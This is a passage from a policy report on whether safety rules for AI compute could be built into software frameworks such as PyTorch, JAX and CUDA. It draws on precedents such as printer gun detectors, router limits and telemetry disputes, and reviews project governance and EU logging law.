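Other states have mostly targeted people who make guns or share designs. Washington's bill to require blocking technology died in March (BillTrack50, *WA HB2321*, 2026), but the governor signed a separate bill on printed guns and their digital blueprints that month, according to the gun-safety group Everytown (2026). To avoid a veto, Colorado lawmakers dropped a ban on distributing instructions from their bill but kept a ban on manufacturing printed guns (Steamboat Pilot, *To avoid governor's veto, Colorado Democrats drop key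 provision from bill*, 2026).

Experts disagree about whether the blocking will work. In *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), a manager at Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes and could profit from such a rule, said the technique was mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, supports the legislation but called it "more of a political statement than anything else", because he expects criminals to get round it. EFF's Rory Mir worried about harmless objects that look like gun parts, such as pipes and wall hooks.

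Even a small error rate could be a nuisance. Decker estimates that the world has more than three million 3D printers. If each had a detector and made two objects a week, and the detectors wrongly rejected one harmless object in a thousand, they would block about 6,000 harmless jobs every week. A stricter detector would catch more gun parts but also block more harmless jobs.

The dispute over open firmware remains unsettled because the final law does not specify whether a printer with replaceable firmware can qualify. The FCC faced a similar question with routers, but a router manufacturer can store the few radio limits separately from the rest of the software. A gun detector has to examine every job before the printer starts, so it is harder to protect while leaving the rest of the software open.

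### Why some rules lasted

A rule is easier to implement when the software can recognise exactly what the rule covers. Routers compare a power level with a limit, image editors look for a mark that central banks designed to be detected, and DJI's drones compared their position with a map. Gun parts carry no such mark, so New York and California have made their laws depend on technology that may not be developed. Among AI rules, Petrie's allowance of clock cycles is closer to the router's power limit, while enforcing a list of dangerous models is closer to detecting gun parts.

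DJI's experience shows that a rule also needs someone with a continuing reason to maintain it. The central banks want to stop counterfeiters, so they supply the detector and pay for its upkeep. DJI had to maintain its geofence itself, for the benefit of airports and the public, and stopped when it considered the work unnecessary. The FCC can keep manufacturers following a rule by fining them, though TP-Link's response shows that a company threatened with a fine may restrict far more than the law requires.

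None of the five rules has reliably bound people who can edit the software. The central banks accept that free image editors lack the detector, and California exempted open-source operating systems almost four months before the age signal was due to start. European Union law also puts lighter duties on many open-source projects. The Californian exemption probably weakens the law only a little, since most children use phones and tablets with commercial operating systems.

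The same exemption in a law on AI software would leave a much larger gap, because it would cover PyTorch, JAX, Triton and the published part of Nvidia's driver, which the largest AI developers use every day. The law would still apply to Nvidia's closed libraries and signed firmware.

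## Would the maintainers of AI frameworks agree to enforce rules?

If lawmakers exempt open-source software, PyTorch and JAX will include a safety rule only if their maintainers choose to add it. The maintainers would probably accept a log that operators can switch off, since related projects already have one. They have much less reason to accept a compulsory limit, which would drive away users and bring them little benefit. Nvidia is in a different position because it needs the US government's permission to sell many of its chips abroad.

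### Who decides what goes into PyTorch

The PyTorch Foundation raises and spends PyTorch's money but does not manage its code. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as members of the foundation's first governing board. All six design AI chips, so each would want to know whether a rule burdened its own chips more than its rivals'.

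A Platinum member pays $350,000 a year and appoints one board member, according to the charter in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*. But the charter keeps the board out of technical decisions, including the choice of licence. Maintainers make those decisions, and they hold their positions as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Under the governance rules that PyTorch published with version 2.1, a compulsory log would go through these stages:

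1. Whoever proposes the log opens a public discussion on GitHub, the site that hosts PyTorch's code. Every substantial addition to the core framework needs one.
2. The maintainers of the affected part of PyTorch decide, normally by majority vote.
3. Maintainers of other parts can dispute the decision. If the two groups can't agree, the core maintainers, who oversee the whole project, settle the matter. They can also veto any decision made at the level below.
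4. If the core maintainers can't agree, the lead core maintainer decides and explains the decision publicly.

Alban Desmaison is PyTorch's lead core maintainer, according to a list updated in June (PyTorch, 2026). Three-quarters of the core maintainers can remove the lead, and so can four-fifths of the foundation's board. On a board of 15, removing the lead would take 12 votes, so any four members could block it. With a two-thirds majority and the Linux Foundation's approval, the board could also amend the charter and give itself a say over the code. Maintainers who objected could then leave and continue PyTorch under another name.

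Companies pay most of the maintainers, which limits their independence. Meta said in 2022 that it had committed hundreds of engineers to PyTorch. At an illustrative $500,000 each, 200 engineers would cost $100 million a year. Membership fees are much smaller. Testing alone costs more than $18 million a year, as much as 51 Platinum members pay. When PyTorch published the version 2.1 rules, only Facebook employees could trigger the last step in adding code. A rule that Meta strongly opposed would therefore have had little chance, whatever the formal procedure.

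Other projects have simpler arrangements:

| Software | Who would approve a contested rule | Who pays for most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Individual maintainers, after a public discussion | Meta and other large companies |
| JAX | Google | Google |
| CUDA | Nvidia, without public discussion | Nvidia |
| vLLM and Ray, which serve models and spread work across machines | Each project's own technical leaders | Start-ups and larger companies that use them |
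| tinygrad, a small framework | The start-up tiny corp | The start-up's investors and customers |

Google and Nvidia could each adopt a rule with a single management decision. Smaller projects matter because operators could switch to them to avoid the rule. For instance, tinygrad can run models on some GPUs without the vendor's libraries. Its few developers would have little time to implement a safety rule and would lose little by refusing.

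### Logs that frameworks already contain

PyTorch's maintainers have already accepted a form of logging. The framework contains hooks that can report which of its main functions a program has used. The hooks do nothing until an operator connects them to a logging system. Large companies find this logging useful when thousands of employees share a cluster.

vLLM and Ray go further and send anonymous usage data to their developers by default. vLLM's reports include the type and number of GPUs and the kind of model. Users can turn the reporting off in both programs. The PyTorch Foundation took in both projects in 2025, so it evidently doesn't regard such reporting as incompatible with open source.

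A safety log could use the same hooks to record the size and length of a training run. The maintainers would find it harder to accept a log that operators could not turn off, or one that went to a government.

### What a rule would cost the maintainers

Maintainers want people to use their software, and a burdensome rule would encourage users to switch frameworks or support a fork. A rule also needs continuing work. Three engineers to test it on every supported chip and answer users' complaints would cost $1.5 million a year at the same illustrative rate, which is more than four Platinum members pay combined.

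Legal liability is a less obvious drawback. Open-source licences disclaim almost all liability, but a project that promised accurate safety records would weaken that disclaimer, because a company or regulator that relied on a false record might blame the project. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A foundation that charged for certified logs might lose that exemption.

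### What could make a rule attractive

Customers may ask for records, but their demand will mostly reach the companies that build software with the frameworks. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications has to explain its decisions to auditors, and would rather buy a logging function than write one. An auditor mostly wants to know what the finished system did with each loan application. The bank's own program has that information, while PyTorch processes only blocks of numbers.

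Access to foreign markets gives Nvidia a stronger incentive to enforce rules than it gives PyTorch's maintainers. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds while Congress was considering tighter export controls. PyTorch's maintainers have almost no such incentive, because published software generally needs no export licence.

A dominant vendor might also welcome rules that hurt its competitors more than they hurt it. The 2023 plan for GPUs that need a periodic signal from a regulator relies partly on this idea. Its author expected Nvidia to accept even onerous regulation that strengthened its market position, and perhaps to lobby for harder forms of verification that smaller chipmakers could not afford. As a precedent, the author said Nvidia had pushed for shared graphics standards to include features its rivals handled badly, then encouraged game developers to use them.

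The argument is plausible for paperwork and secure firmware, which cost about the same to develop whether a company sells a thousand chips or a million. But Nvidia's main competitors now include Google, Amazon and AMD, which can also afford the engineers. Nvidia's trade association also opposed the Chip Security Act, although a verification duty might have burdened smaller firms more. The 2023 plan predicted that Nvidia would resist a cap on computing power per customer, since it would directly reduce sales.

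*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, the later proposal to put safety certificates in CUDA, gives no reason for Nvidia to agree. Its author asks why a company that has profited from growing demand would limit which models its GPUs can run, and considers "economic incentives and industry consensus" bigger open questions than the technology.

### Telemetry in Audacity and Go

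Users have reacted angrily to measures much milder than a safety rule. In May 2021 the new owner of Audacity, a free audio editor, proposed adding telemetry, which automatically reports how people use a program. It would have been off by default, but the data would have gone through services run by Google and the Russian company Yandex. Thousands of people registered their disapproval on GitHub, and the owner abandoned the plan within weeks.

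In July a new privacy policy caused a second dispute, partly because it mentioned sharing data with law enforcement. Some news sites called the program spyware, and volunteers started several forks, of which Tenacity is the best known. The company responded to the protest by apologising and rewriting the policy. Audacity kept most of its users and remained far more popular than any of the forks.

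Google's programming language Go had a similar dispute in February 2023. Russ Cox, who then led the project, proposed that Go's development tools collect simple counts, such as how often people used a feature, and report them by default, with an option to refuse. His design avoided personal data and made the results public, but many developers objected to the default. Later that month he changed the proposal so that the tools would send data only with the user's permission. The version released in August 2024 keeps the counts on the user's computer unless the user agrees to upload them.

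Asking users for permission to collect data was an acceptable compromise for Go because the Go team needs only a reasonable sample of users. A regulator can't rely on volunteers, since an operator with something to hide won't volunteer. It might be better to keep records locally and have operators upload them only when a law requires it. Developers could inspect the format in advance, and most would never have to send anything.

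Many developers accept the usage reporting in Microsoft's code editor, so the disputes over Audacity and Go don't prove that PyTorch's users would revolt. But those two projects had only proposed to count how often features were used, to help their own developers. Users would probably be more suspicious of a log intended for a regulator, particularly if they lived outside the regulator's country.

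### Russian maintainers and sanctions

Maintainers respond differently when a law leaves them little choice. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the project's list of official maintainers. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, defended the decision. Another maintainer later explained that the removals followed legal advice about US sanctions on the developers' employers.

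Linux developers normally argue publicly about even small changes, but no public debate preceded the removal. The Linux Foundation and maintainers in the United States complied because the sanctions could affect them. The removal affected only who could hold an official position. The Russians' code stayed in Linux, which Russian companies could keep using and modifying.

The same law could apply to PyTorch, since its foundation is part of the American Linux Foundation. Congress could probably make the foundation include a logging rule in official releases, though the foundation could object on free-speech grounds, as publishers of code have before. Congress would have much more trouble keeping the rest of the world using those releases.

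China's role in PyTorch has grown quickly. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and, according to the foundation, received a seat on its board. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon also became Platinum members. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) reports that more than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to the foundation's projects. Huawei and Cambricon have both been on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies but does not cover published code.

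These members would have good reason to distrust a log designed in Washington. On a board of 15, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon would need only one ally to block the removal of a lead maintainer who opposed the log. If they lost, they could maintain a Chinese fork. The foundation could also leave the United States. The organisation behind RISC-V, an open chip design, moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions.

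### What EU law requires now

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their life, but this rule applies to finished products rather than frameworks. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and some that control the safety of products such as lifts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation.

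The most specific requirements apply to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The provider, the company that puts its name on the system, is responsible for meeting the requirements. The requirements would not make a developer record how many chips it used to train a frontier model.

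Providers were due to start logging in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act took effect six days before the deadline and postponed the duty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Systems that form part of regulated products have until August 2028. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

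Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system have a separate duty to help its provider comply. They must sign an agreement with the provider about the information, technical access and other assistance they will give. The European Commission's *Article 25* exempts those who offer such tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the product is a general-purpose AI model. PyTorch's and JAX's developers therefore don't need to sign such an agreement, though *Recital 89* encourages them to document their work. Nvidia can't use this exemption for its closed CUDA libraries, so it may have to provide information to a customer that builds a high-risk system, but it would not have to put a rule into CUDA.

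The 2026 amendment kept the exemption. Its main change to this paragraph was to add AI models explicitly to the products whose suppliers must make an agreement (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software, comes closer to regulating the frameworks themselves. It defines open-source software stewards as organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation probably qualifies. A steward must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of security flaws, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). It must also cooperate with the authorities. They can't fine a steward for violations, but they can fine a commercial manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5%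 of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Logging by stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | The remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Logging by high-risk systems in regulated products |

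Sources differ on whether stewards already have to report. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that all entities must now report, and TechTarget specifically includes stewards. But the article that extends the reporting duty to stewards does not apply until December 2027, so a steward could argue that it doesn't have to report until then.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to make their products log security-related activity, such as access to data, if their risk assessment calls for it. Users must be able to opt out of this logging, but a compulsory safety rule for AI could not allow them to opt out.

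### What could change the balance

Governments could ask for logging when they buy software. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office recommend voluntary contract terms for providers and their suppliers, and these terms could include a common set of records. American experience suggests that such requirements can cover large vendors but not community projects. After a series of cyberattacks, the Biden administration required companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they had developed it securely, but agencies did not need an attestation for open-source software they downloaded for free. The Trump administration made the scheme optional in January 2026, when vendors had less than two years of experience with the standard attestation form.

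Public money could remove the objection that volunteers can't afford the work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has paid to maintain dozens of open-source projects since 2022 and gave €1 million to the GNOME desktop. In July 2025 GitHub proposed a similar European fund of at least €350 million. The German payments show that projects will accept government money for security work they already want, but not that maintainers would take money to restrict their users. A payment of $1.5 million a year for a logging team would hardly influence Meta or Google.

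Legal protection might appeal more to large companies. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a safe harbour that would shield companies from liability if they followed good practice, but Congress did not enact it. Ohio has had a narrower version since 2018, which gives a business a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if its security programme follows a recognised standard. A similar law could protect a framework's maintainers from lawsuits over honest mistakes in a safety log. This would remove one reason to refuse to include a log, but maintainers can also avoid those lawsuits by not including one.

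Shared standards for logs are the furthest advanced of these measures. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, describes two draft standards, one international and one European, intended to help providers comply with the AI Act. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers when a system should make a record, what the record should contain and who may read or delete it. A developer could build the logging into software, hardware or both. Neither draft was final by June 2026. The international one had reached its last formal stage and the European one was out for comment, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) by the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith.

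If the standards succeed, a company could ask PyTorch's maintainers for an optional module that produces records in a familiar form. The maintainers could approve such a module much more easily than a rule invented by one government. But the international draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so two products could follow it and still produce logs that an auditor can't read with the same tool. The draft also covers only the operation of AI systems, so someone would have to write another standard for training runs, with agreed ways to count chips, operations and data.
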